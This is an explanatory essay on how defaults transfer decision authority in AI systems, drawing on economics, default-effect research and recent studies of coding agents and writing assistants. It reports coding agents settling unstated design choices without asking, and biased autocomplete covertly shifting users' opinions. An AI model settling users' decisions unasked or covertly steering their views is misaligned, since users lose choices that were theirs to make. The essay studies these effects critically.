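# How much decision authority passes to whoever sets the default in AI systems

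## What is a default, and what does it mean for one to decide?

A default is the outcome that takes effect if a person does nothing. Computer programs, pension plans, leases and insurance forms all have defaults. Since the early 2000s, economists, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether a person who leaves a default in place has chosen it, and how much influence the person who set it gains. AI assistants extend defaults to things that earlier software left blank, such as the text of a letter, the answer to a question or the next step in a task. Users can usually change what the assistant fills in, but they often do not.

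Suppose a tenant receives notice of a rent increase, pastes it into an AI assistant and asks for a reply. The draft thanks the landlord, agrees to the new rent and confirms the starting date, and the tenant sends it. Nobody forced the tenant, who could have asked for a lower figure, asked for repairs in return, checked whether the notice was valid, or started looking for another flat. But the tenant had asked only for a reply, without saying whether to accept the increase, so it is not obvious who decided to accept it.

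*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) uses "default option" for whatever determines what happens if someone fails to choose. If the tenant closes the laptop, no letter goes out, and the lease and local law determine the tenant's position. That outcome is the default, and the assistant did not set it. The draft is strictly a pre-filled output rather than a default, meaning content or an action that an AI puts in place for the user to accept, change or reject. It works like a default because accepting it takes one click, while anything else takes thought and typing.

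### Four forms of AI default

The simplest kind of default is a setting that the maker has already chosen. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps push AI features on their users, gives the example of Notion, a note-taking and database program. A new Notion database includes a field for an AI-written summary, and a user who does not want the field has to delete it. AI models have defaults of this kind too. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), an audit of the values that models apply as shipped, points out that the median user receives those values, since steering a model elsewhere requires knowing what to ask for. One of its scenarios is close to the tenant's. After a bad day at work, a user with little in savings and no new job asks for a resignation letter effective immediately. The model can write the letter, on the ground that an adult knows their own situation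 best. Or it can first go through savings, health insurance and the possibility of a leave of absence, at the risk of sounding like a lecture, and then write whatever the user decides. The user gets whichever response the model gives by default, and may never learn that there was another.

One kind of default is a pre-filled draft or field, as in the tenant's case. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, describes people who ask an assistant to "write this for me" or "tell me what to say" and then use the result with no more comment than "perfect". Because the description covers clusters of conversations that show worrying patterns, it shows that people do this, but not how many.

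An unstated assumption inside a generated output is harder to spot. The tenant's draft rests on two assumptions, that the increase is lawful and that the tenant means to stay. The tenant could rewrite every sentence for tone and correct the date without changing either one. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) raises a broader question about society, namely which explanations AI outputs present as the default and which social arrangements they portray as normal, meaning both usual and right. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) makes a related point about values. A model's standard for a reasonable response comes from its training and from corporate design decisions, and a user who treats the output as neutral information may adopt that standard without knowing it. An assumption of this kind fits the strict definition of a default better than the draft around it does, because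 it stays in any version of the letter the tenant sends unless the tenant notices it and takes it out.

A default can also be an action that goes ahead unless someone stops it. Suppose the assistant has access to the tenant's mailbox and announces that it will send the acceptance of the rent increase at six o'clock. If the tenant does nothing, they accept the increase, so the strict definition of a default applies.

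Advice, orders and the removal of options differ from defaults, although products often combine them. If the assistant had written only "I would accept this", that would be advice, and nothing would happen until the tenant acted on it. An order comes from someone who claims the right to be obeyed and can usually punish disobedience. Removing an option leaves the user nothing to override. *Imposing AI* lists as AI use "by default" the case of Strava, a sports app which introduced AI comments on users' activities with no way to turn them off. Under the strict definition this is not a default, because the company made the decision and gave users no part in it.

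### Choice architecture and libertarian paternalism

Choice architecture is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. The term dates from 2008, but Thaler and Sunstein had already described the idea in a 2003 essay. In their example, a cafeteria director discovers that the order of the food affects what people eat. The director can arrange the food to make the customers best off, arrange it at random, or arrange it to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein ask whether anyone would argue for either of the last two.

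Thaler and Sunstein's other main example is the 401(k), an American workplace retirement savings plan. Under most of these plans, employees had to fill in a form to join. The alternative was to enrol everyone who did not opt out, which raised initial enrolment from 49 to 86 percent in one study they report.

Sunstein and Thaler call a policy paternalistic if the person selecting it aims to influence other people's choices in a way that makes them better off. They want "better off" measured as objectively as possible, not simply inferred from what people choose. The policy is libertarian if it forces nobody. For example, cafeteria customers can still take dessert, and employees can still leave the savings plan. In their longer companion article, *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003), they describe steering people in welfare-promoting directions "without eliminating freedom of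 choice".

Because the definition depends on the aim of whoever sets the default, it covers fewer AI defaults than one might expect. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan automatically is a libertarian paternalist if the aim is to give them something to live on in old age, but not if the aim is only to please the firm that runs the plan, even though the form is identical. *Imposing AI* classifies AI features that are switched on by default as "Bad Defaults", a category for settings that are not in the user's best interest. If that is right, switching them on is hardly paternalism. In the case of the tenant's draft, perhaps nobody at the company that built the assistant had any aim regarding rents.

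The libertarian half of the definition requires only that the person could have done otherwise, and the tenant could. The tenant therefore had the right to decide, but someone else may have controlled what was decided.

### Authority without command

Decision authority is the power to settle which of the available options takes effect. Herbert Simon's work on offices helps explain how it passes from one person to another. Simon (1946) wrote in *The Proverbs of Administration* that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another's decision guide his behaviour, "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". He put it slightly differently in the fourth edition of *Administrative Behavior* (1997, first published in 1947), where the subordinate follows the decision without independently examining its merits.

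A tenant who sends the draft unread accepts authority under both wordings. A tenant who reads it, thinks it a mistake and sends it anyway out of weariness accepts authority under the earlier wording, but this is doubtful under the later one, because that tenant did examine the merits.

Neither version requires the person with authority to rank higher in the organisation. In Simon's example, an executive accepts a secretary's authority by leaving a decision about file cabinets to the secretary and adopting the recommendation without re-examining it. The tenant who sends the assistant's draft unread accepts the assistant's authority in roughly the same way. A subordinate accepts authority only within limits, which Simon calls the "zone of acceptance", and disobeys beyond them. A draft that offered the landlord twice the increase would presumably fall outside the tenant's zone.

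Simon treats advice and authority as separate kinds of influence, because advice has to persuade, whereas a person exercising authority wants acquiescence without trying to convince. So the tenant takes advice if the assistant gives reasons for accepting and the tenant weighs them, but accepts authority if they send the same letter without considering any reasons.

Simon would count the tenant's keypress as a decision, because he uses the word for any process that narrows the possible actions down to one, including a typist's reflexes. But he also observes that although the machine gunner, not the major, fights the battle, the major is likely to have more influence on how it ends because he chose where to put the gun.

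### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) modeled this contrast mathematically. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions, whoever holds the right. Shareholders, for instance, have limited control over a board that may itself be swayed by the top executives, who in turn often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. Aghion and Tirole attribute the gap between formal and real authority to differences in information. A person with the right to decide can always reverse a subordinate, but will refrain if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are not too far apart.

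In the model, a principal holds the right to decide and an agent makes a proposal. There are at least three possible projects, and they all look alike before anyone investigates. The principal has probability *E* of learning what every project is worth, and the agent has probability *e*.

- With probability *E* the principal knows, and picks the project that the principal likes best, whatever the agent has proposed.
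- With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only the agent knows. The agent proposes the project that the agent likes best, and the principal approves it.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither knows, and nothing happens.

The agent therefore has real authority in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases.

In the tenant's case, the tenant is the principal and the assistant is the agent. For illustration, suppose tenants who receive such a notice know enough about their rights and the local market to judge the possible replies in 30% of cases (*E* = 0.3), and the assistant does in 90%. The assistant then has real authority in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9), although the tenant controls whether a reply is sent in all of them. If tenants read up on the rent rules and *E* rises to 0.8, the assistant's share drops to 18%.

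A tenant who told the assistant to answer as it saw fit and send the result would give away formal authority as well. The assistant would then decide whenever it was informed, so its share of decisions would rise from 0.63 to 0.9. The difference of 0.27 is *E* × *e*, the share of cases in which both sides know what the options are worth. More generally, Aghion and Tirole state that, with the parties' efforts held fixed, it matters who has formal authority only when both are informed. In the model, the right to overrule the draft therefore doesn't help a tenant who knows nothing about rents.

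The tenant does not necessarily lose by this. Aghion and Tirole include a measure of congruence, α, which in the simplest version of the model is the probability that principal and agent prefer the same project. If α is 0.8, the draft departs from what an informed tenant would have chosen in 0.63 × 0.2 of cases, or about 13 percent. In another 50 percent of cases, the assistant has real authority and the tenant gets the letter they would have wanted anyway, with less work. *The social consequences of AI delegation* acknowledges that AI advice can widen access to expertise and show people alternatives they would not have considered.

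Congruence also affects how hard the principal looks. If *B* is the value to the principal of the best project, the gain from becoming informed is (1 − α*e*)*B*, and the principal investigates until further effort is no longer worthwhile. With α at 0.8, the gain is 76 percent of *B* with a poor assistant (*e* = 0.3) and 28 percent with a good one (*e* = 0.9). A better assistant thus gains real authority both because *e* is higher and because the principal reasonably checks less, which lowers *E*. Overload and urgency also reduce checking in the model, and *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that in high-pressure and high-volume work, human approval can become a rubber stamp on an option that the machine has framed.

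These results rest on strong assumptions. Information is all or nothing, so a person understands a rent notice either fully or not at all. The principal loses nothing by overruling the agent. For each party, at least one project is bad enough that someone with no information would rather do nothing than pick blindly. The agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than no project, so it is rational for the principal to approve a proposal without understanding it.

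That last assumption is doubtful for the tenant, since agreeing in writing to an invalid increase could easily be worse than not replying. Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one of the candidate projects is harmful and the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify. The principal's formal right then regains some effect, because the principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful project. Before sending anything, a tenant can similarly ask the assistant to show from the lease and the rent rules that the notice is valid. A tenant who just presses send is not behaving like the principal in the model, but Simon's definition still applies because it does not require the subordinate to be rational.

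In the model, an agent who has learned nothing admits it and recommends inaction, but a language model asked for a letter will generally write one even when it has no relevant information. If the tenant cannot tell an informed draft from an uninformed one, the draft may determine the outcome in up to 1 − *E* of cases, which is 0.7 instead of 0.63. In the additional 0.07, the outcome does not reflect anyone's knowledge of the options.

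Aghion and Tirole drop the assumption of costless overruling in an extension that they call contingent delegation. The agent goes ahead without prior approval, and the principal can stop the project afterwards at a cost. The principal steps in only when the stakes are higher than that cost, and otherwise lets the project stand, even knowing that another would have been better. The same applies to the letter that goes out at six o'clock. If stopping it means finding the right menu, or ringing the landlord to take it back, a tenant who knows that a counter-offer would have saved a few pounds a month may still let the acceptance stand, and then *E* overstates the share of cases that the tenant controls.

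## How strongly do defaults move people, and why?

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a person who knows what the options are worth overrides a default unless the trouble of doing so outweighs the benefit. Experiments outside AI suggest that people keep defaults more often than the model predicts, even when a single click would change them. Researchers usually measure a default's influence by the default effect, the difference between the share of people who choose an option when it is the default and the share who choose it when another option is the default.

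### Organ donors and pension savers

The best-known evidence is about organ donation. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. One group imagined having just moved to a state where people are not donors unless they sign up, another imagined a state where people are donors unless they opt out, and a third had to choose with no default. Anyone could change their status with a mouse click. Of the people who had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 percent of those who had to opt out.

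In the group without a default, 79 percent agreed, so nearly all of the effect came from the opt-in rule. A legislator who adopts that rule decides the matter for about 37 of every 100 people, who would say yes if simply asked, while the opt-out rule produces roughly the answers people give anyway. The sample was small and the question hypothetical, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries, where the gap was wider. In Germany, 12 percent of people were registered donors under an opt-in rule, while 99.98 percent of people in Austria counted as donors under an opt-out rule. The Netherlands, which also had an opt-in rule, reached only 27.5 percent after sending out more than 12 million letters asking people to register. But the Austrian figure counts everyone who did not object, including those who never thought about the matter.

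Whoever sets the default largely controls the donor register but has much less influence over actual transplants. After controlling for differences such as religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised donations from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people, an increase of 16 percent. Families can object, and doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent. The review *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) also treats presumed consent as one factor among many, and stresses investment in the health care needed to obtain and transplant organs.

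The main pension study used records of what employees did with their own money. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that began in April 1998 to enrol new employees in its 401(k) plan unless they opted out. They compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before, at a point when both groups had been there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 86 percent with automatic enrolment and 37 percent without it. (Thaler and Sunstein's figure of 49 percent describes the earlier group about a year later, when more of them had signed up.)

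The company also had to choose a default contribution rate for new employees, and it chose 3 percent of pay. Among participants hired under automatic enrolment, 76 percent contributed exactly that, compared with 11 percent of participants in the earlier group at the same stage. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay, partly because reluctant savers had joined at the low rate. But Madrian and Shea calculated that these new joiners could not explain all the clustering at 3 percent, because roughly 12 percent of the new employees would have been in the plan anyway at some other rate. The same default brought in people who would have saved nothing and held back some who would have saved more. After a year of service, the company added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of pay, so an employee who stayed at 3 percent gave up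 company money worth 1.5 percent of pay every year.

The default also affected some employees more than others. Automatic enrolment cut the gap in participation between the best-paid and worst-paid groups from about 55 percentage points to 15. The company's choice of default therefore had the most effect on employees who were low-paid, young, black or Hispanic, who had been least likely to sign up by themselves.

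### The average effect and the dispute over it

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, defaults shifted decisions by 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), where the standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. In the studies where people either took an option or did not, making it the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points on average.

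The results varied widely. Of the 58, 46 showed a statistically significant increase in the share of people choosing the default option, 10 showed no significant change, and 2 showed a significant decrease. Sampling error explains almost none of this variation, so someone setting a new default cannot count on a 27-point effect.

Averages like this may also be too high, because journals prefer studies that find an effect. Researchers disagree about how much this publication bias inflates the measured effects of nudges, a broader category that includes reminders, labels and plate sizes as well as defaults. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects of nudges and found an average *d* of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this bias and found an average of 0.04. *No reason to expect large and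 consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) found corrected averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

These findings apply less clearly to defaults than the titles suggest. Maier and colleagues gave no separate estimate for defaults, which belong to the category of nudges that change the structure of a decision. The corrected average effect for that category was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence favoured neither an effect nor its absence. Szaszi and colleagues named defaults as an exception to their conclusion.

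Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn raised a second objection on their blog Data Colada. *Meaningless Means #1* (2022) argues that an average over such different interventions has no useful meaning. One of the largest effects in the data came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta after it served bigger portions. The post also points out that the correction by Maier and colleagues puts the effect of every financial nudge at zero, including a default in car insurance. That is hard to believe, especially given the 49-point rise in pension enrolment at the company Madrian and Shea studied.

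Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to an assumption that true effects spread symmetrically around their mean. A symmetrical spread centred near zero requires almost as many negative effects as positive ones, but 91 percent of the observed effects are positive, so the models imply that researchers left many negative effects unpublished. A lopsided spread, with many effects close to zero and a few large ones, would also fit the data. The article proposes looking only at the positive effects, which average 0.26 under the model that Maier and colleagues used. However, an average of positive effects is always positive, and it doesn't measure how often a nudge works.

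The evidence of publication bias is weak for defaults in particular. When Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for missing studies, the test indicated that large effects were underrepresented, and correcting for this raised the average effect to 0.80. Perhaps researchers do not bother to publish results everyone expects. Such tests are unreliable when results vary so much, and Jachimowicz and colleagues themselves advise caution. It is reasonable to conclude that defaults often have a large effect, but the average of 27 points is a rough estimate.

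### How much of the effect lasts

An effect measured in the first year may shrink later. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied nine American firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly contribution increases, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as people might have done after reading early research, suggested that the policies raised saving by an average of 2.6 percent of income. The full long-run estimate was 0.6 percent.

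Part of the difference comes from job changes, which have nothing to do with who decided. Employees changed jobs often, sometimes before they had a right to the company's contributions, and on leaving they cashed out 42 percent of their balances. The other causes do bear on authority. Employees who had to sign up for themselves gradually did so, and raised their contributions faster than those who had been enrolled automatically. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, shows participation in one group that had to sign up rising from about 25 percent in the first month to 80 percent by the twentieth. Many employees also refused the yearly increases. Across 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase, 36 percent the second and 29 percent the third, although earlier research had put acceptance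 at about 85 percent. Acceptance was higher, at around 60 percent, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. For many employees, the firm's default had more effect on when they began to save than on how much they ended up saving.

These records do not show why people kept the default. A field experiment on search engines provides better evidence. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users, nearly all of whom searched with Google, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. They randomly assigned the Google users in their final sample of 1,461 people to several groups.

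One group had to choose a search engine and got help setting it. Only 1.2 percent switched to Microsoft's Bing. Taken alone, this suggests that Google's position as the default keeps very few people from using the search engine they want.

Allcott and colleagues offered another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81 percent accepted. Nobody then told them to switch back, and 66 percent of those who had accepted were still using Bing after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months. In a survey of people who had stayed with Bing, 38 percent said they preferred it and 42 percent said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to.

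A third offer paid people to use Bing for two weeks, after which they had to choose. Of those who had switched, 33 percent kept Bing, and two thirds of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected. The switchers differed from the group that chose at the outset mainly in having tried Bing. A default can therefore change what people want, because it determines which product they get to know. Aghion and Tirole assume that people learn about their options through their own effort, but here that knowledge depended partly on who had set the default.

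### Effort, recommendation and reference point

Psychologists mostly explain the default effect by three mechanisms. Keeping the default saves effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they use it as the reference point for judging the other options. A default can work in all three ways at once, but the mechanisms have different implications for who made the decision.

Effort includes thinking as well as clicking and filling in forms. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, changing the answer took only one click, yet the default effect was 40 points, so physical effort cannot explain much of it. Thinking takes time, and the four experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) varied how long people had to decide. Making the desired action the default helped more when people had to decide quickly, and helped little or not at all when they had longer.

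Someone who keeps a default to save effort has not judged its merits, so the result reflects only the default-setter's judgment. Keeping it can still be sensible, since a person may decide that choosing a search engine is not worth five minutes and leave the default-setter with authority over something they consider minor. But a person who forgot to switch back to Google made no such decision. Allcott and colleagues estimate that this kind of inattention matters far more for search engines than the effort of switching, which they find negligible. In their model, about 34 percent of users never consider the choice.

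The second mechanism, which involves more thought, is that people treat the default as a recommendation. Madrian and Shea concluded that many employees took the default contribution and fund as investment advice from the company. If people do treat defaults this way, their trust in whoever set the default should matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues report that Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) found defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them. Effort alone does not predict this difference, because distrust does not reduce the work of opting out.

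People who follow a default because they see it as a recommendation can have reasons for doing so. An employee might think that the company knows more about pensions, has no motive to mislead its staff, and picked 3 percent for a reason. Aghion and Tirole's principal reasons in a similar way when approving a proposal from a better-informed agent with similar aims. Authority still passes, at least on Simon's later definition, because the employee has considered who made the proposal but has not examined its merits. How good the employee's reasoning is depends on whether anyone meant the default as advice. Madrian and Shea note that 3 percent was the standard rate at firms with automatic enrolment, so an employee who took it as a considered view of how much to save may have seen advice where the company intended none. The tenant who sends an assistant's draft because "it must know about rents"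 runs the same risk.

The third mechanism depends on loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If people see an option as what they already have, giving it up feels like a loss, so the alternatives have to offer more to make up for it. In an experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues also describe, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) arbitrarily labelled policy options as the status quo, and the label made an option more attractive.

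A person influenced in this way may compare the options carefully, prefer the default and be able to give reasons, yet might have preferred the alternative for equally good reasons if it had been labeled the default. The default-setter has then influenced the person's judgment, whereas inertia involves no judgment. Of the three kinds of influence, this kind is probably the hardest for the person to notice.

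It is unclear which mechanism contributes most to the effect of defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two raters judge how likely each study's design was to trigger each mechanism. Effects were larger where a default looked like a recommendation or the status quo, while the ease of keeping the default made no detectable difference. But the raters were guessing at what participants thought, and few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Governments and firms do vary this. Chile, for example, first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, then required a notarised statement.

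### When defaults fail

Defaults are weakest when they go against a firm view people already hold. Beshears, Guo and colleagues, in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, studied a pension plan that took 12 percent of pay by default, four times the usual share. After a year, only 25 percent of employees remained at that rate. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, about 65 percent of new employees were at the 3 percent default after a similar period. In Simon's terms, a 12 percent deduction fell outside most employees' zone of acceptance.

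Preferences may also explain some of the variation in default effects between subject areas. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in consumer choices and smaller ones in environmental choices, and speculated that people hold their environmental preferences more firmly. The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option, and that telling people about the nudge makes no difference. If so, a default-setter has most authority over people with weak preferences or none. This group can be large. When Virginia required people to state whether they would be organ donors, about 24 percent of the first million were undecided, according to Johnson and Goldstein.

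A strong preference protects people from a default only if they notice that there is something to change. Some of the Google users in the search experiment had strong preferences, and even offering $25 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share among them to only 74 percent. But Allcott and colleagues calculate that if Bing became the default on every browser, its market share would rise by 39 points, and users would be worse off by the equivalent of $73 each per year. Many of them would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google.

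## What gets decided when an AI fills in the answer?

A pension default settles one or two things, which are listed on the enrolment form, so an employee who never thinks about the 3 percent contribution rate can still find it there. An AI that fills in an answer usually settles much more, and most of what it settles isn't listed separately.

### One request to a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands for its user. Suppose the owner of an online shop tells one to "add payments to this shop". To produce something that works, the agent has to settle at least these matters:

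- which company processes the payments, and therefore what fees the shop pays and how customers can pay
- whether customers type their card details on the shop's own page or on the payment company's
- whether the shop sells single items, subscriptions or both
- whether customers have to open an account first
- where the shop keeps its record of who has paid
- what happens when a payment fails or a customer wants a refund, even if the answer is "nothing"

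*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) includes a shortened response to almost the same request. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, was working on a project-management app. It picked Stripe to handle payments, explained that Stripe is the standard for such apps, installed Stripe's software, and wrote code for the checkout and for tracking customers' subscriptions. The choice of Stripe was the only decision it announced and gave a reason for. Subscriptions came up only as a technical detail, although many owners would care more about how they charge customers than about which company collects the money.

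The tenant's draft letter has no effect until the tenant sends it. Claude Code, however, can install packages and save the new code to the project in a single run. If the owner then does nothing, Stripe stays in the project, which makes it a default in the strict sense.

Ong and Vikati tested what the agent picks when nobody specifies a product. They wrote 100 prompts in 20 categories, such as payments, databases and login systems, without naming a tool in any of them. They ran the prompts on three Claude models in four new software projects, leaving out categories that did not apply to a project. They repeated every run three times and reset the project after each prompt. Of the 2,430 responses, 2,073 contained a clear first choice.

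In some categories the agent nearly always made the same choice. Stripe accounted for 64 of the 70 payment picks, and the other six were mock-ups that the agent built itself. The agent sometimes named PayPal and a few other payment companies as second choices. GitHub Actions, a service that tests and publishes code automatically, accounted for 94 percent of the picks in its category. The picks varied more in other categories, and in eight of the 20, every outside product got less than half of the picks. In 12 percent of all picks the agent wrote the component itself instead of using an outside product, as it did every time it added a login system to the Python project.

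The agent rarely asked first. In 136 responses, under 6 percent of the total, it asked a clarifying question instead of choosing, for example about how much work a system would have to handle. In another 68, it asked for permission to proceed.

No developers took part in the study, so it shows what the defaults are but not how many people would keep them. Some of the prompts also asked what to use, as a developer would only if they already knew there was a choice to make. Claude itself extracted the picks from the responses, and when Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these by hand, about 85 percent were right. The effect of wording may matter as much as the totals. Rephrasing a question changed the agent's top pick in about a quarter of cases, so a developer's choice of words could determine the product without the developer intending it.

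The choice of model also made a difference. To translate between code and a database in JavaScript projects, the older Sonnet 4.5 picked a library called Prisma 79 percent of the time, while Opus 4.6 never did. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports results from the same prompts on newer models. The share of components that the agent wrote itself rose to 21.4 percent with Claude Fable 5 and was 20.5 percent with Opus 4.8. For caching, which means keeping copies of frequently used data for quick access, Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own code, but Fable 5 did so in 57 percent of cases. The most frequent pick changed in six categories, though Stripe was now the pick in all 21 payment cases. A developer who typed the same request in February and in July could therefore get a different design.

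Some of the reasons Fable 5 gave had more to do with the agent's situation than with the user's needs. In one run it wrote its own login code because the outside service, Supabase, requires an account that only the user can create. A user might have preferred to spend ten minutes opening an account rather than rely on homemade login code, but the agent had already made that choice.

Amplifying, which published both studies, sells private versions of these measurements to software companies that want coding agents to pick their products. It therefore has a commercial interest in portraying the agent as a "gatekeeper". It publishes its data, so others can check the counts, but the counts do not show how much the agent's picks change what developers end up using.

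Academic research suggests the same, although it tested older models. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The study also asked each model to start five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that must react very fast. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safety.

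Twist and colleagues then asked the models which language would be best for each project. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. With the same model and project, a user who asked for advice would often have heard that another language was better, while a user who asked for the program would have got Python without learning that there was a decision to make. The pattern may be weaker in current products, since Twist and colleagues mention early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries when they work in existing projects.

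### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

The shop owner can at least find the word "Stripe" in the code. When an AI suggests how to continue an essay, its contribution mixes with the writer's and can affect the essay even if the writer types every word.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants, on how such suggestions affect people's opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. As a second group typed, they saw suggestions of about 24 words from a model instructed to favour the tests, and could accept them with the tab key. A third group read the model's arguments as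 a list before writing.

In a survey afterwards, people who had written with the suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than the unaided group. The list had a weaker effect, so exposure to new arguments cannot account for the whole shift. About 30 percent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, and their views shifted as well. This result is less certain than the main one because these people chose to accept nothing and so were not a random group.

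In the second experiment, 1,097 people stated their views weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who saw biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's views did not change. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Most people did not notice the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of those who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

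Warnings have worked in other settings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people in a medical task followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasised how often the AI erred instead of how often it was right. In the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people talked with ChatGPT about their misconceptions, and it changed their minds less if they thought it was politically biased. Perhaps a warning helps when people can tell what to guard against, such as a wrong diagnosis or an opponent's argument. It is harder to see a suggested ending to one's own sentence as a mistake or an opponent's argument. This is speculation, because the experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

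Williams-Ceci and colleagues made their assistants one-sided and measured participants' attitudes shortly after they wrote. It is unknown whether the shift in attitudes lasts, or how large it would be with an ordinary assistant. A separate question is whether people could later approve of a change in their views that they never noticed.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how an AI assistant's suggestions get into a writer's text. It draws on interviews with 19 people who had just written about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that argued for one side. Each person watched a replay of their writing session during the interview. Many said that when they paused to think, a suggestion appeared within a second or two, and they stopped working out what they thought and started judging whether they agreed with it. One participant called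 the suggestions "more like a default". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because they "weren't wrong".

A person can easily agree with dozens of statements about social media, so which of them ends up in the essay depends largely on which one the assistant offers. The writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, and in that sense they were, but they had no say in which ideas they saw. Rejecting a suggestion did not always remove its influence. Two participants who disliked what they read argued against it, and so still wrote about the assistant's topic.

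Bhat and colleagues also analysed records of 1,291 earlier writing sessions, some with a one-sided assistant and some without AI. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of including that topic in their essay. The odds were 1.65 times as high when counting only the words people typed themselves. These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence because it based its suggestions on what the person had already written, so someone writing about addiction would have received suggestions about addiction. The comparison between groups is more reliable because people were assigned an assistant at random. Compared with people without AI, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections.

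Two of the reasons people gave match explanations of the default effect in other fields. One was effort, since judging a sentence takes less work than composing one, though writers took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant and finished only 7.5 percent sooner. The other was that they read the suggestions as recommendations. One participant thought the vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject, and after about four sentences began pressing tab without reading to the end. This participant had accepted the assistant's authority, on either of Simon's definitions, because it wrote well.

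### Professionals who start from a draft

People writing casually about social media may not have had firm views to begin with. Experts, like the informed principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, should be harder to influence. This can be tested in hospitals that now give their doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, reports that physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average and only one fixed all four. Yet 90 percent considered the drafts trustworthy. A summary by epocrates, a medical information service, adds that physicians sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

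The two figures imply that physicians edited between a fifth and a third of the faulty drafts but left the error in. Changing a draft's wording evidently doesn't guarantee that the editor has examined its content. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) found something similar among beginners editing AI descriptions of videos for blind viewers. They could fill in obvious gaps, but most kept some of the subtle mistakes, such as a wrong statement about which part of a neuron was circled.

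The physicians presumably knew enough medicine to catch many of the errors. But catching them also takes effort, and a draft that looks finished gives a busy doctor little reason to make that effort. Every physician in the simulation worked from drafts, so nobody knows how many mistakes they would have made writing their own replies.

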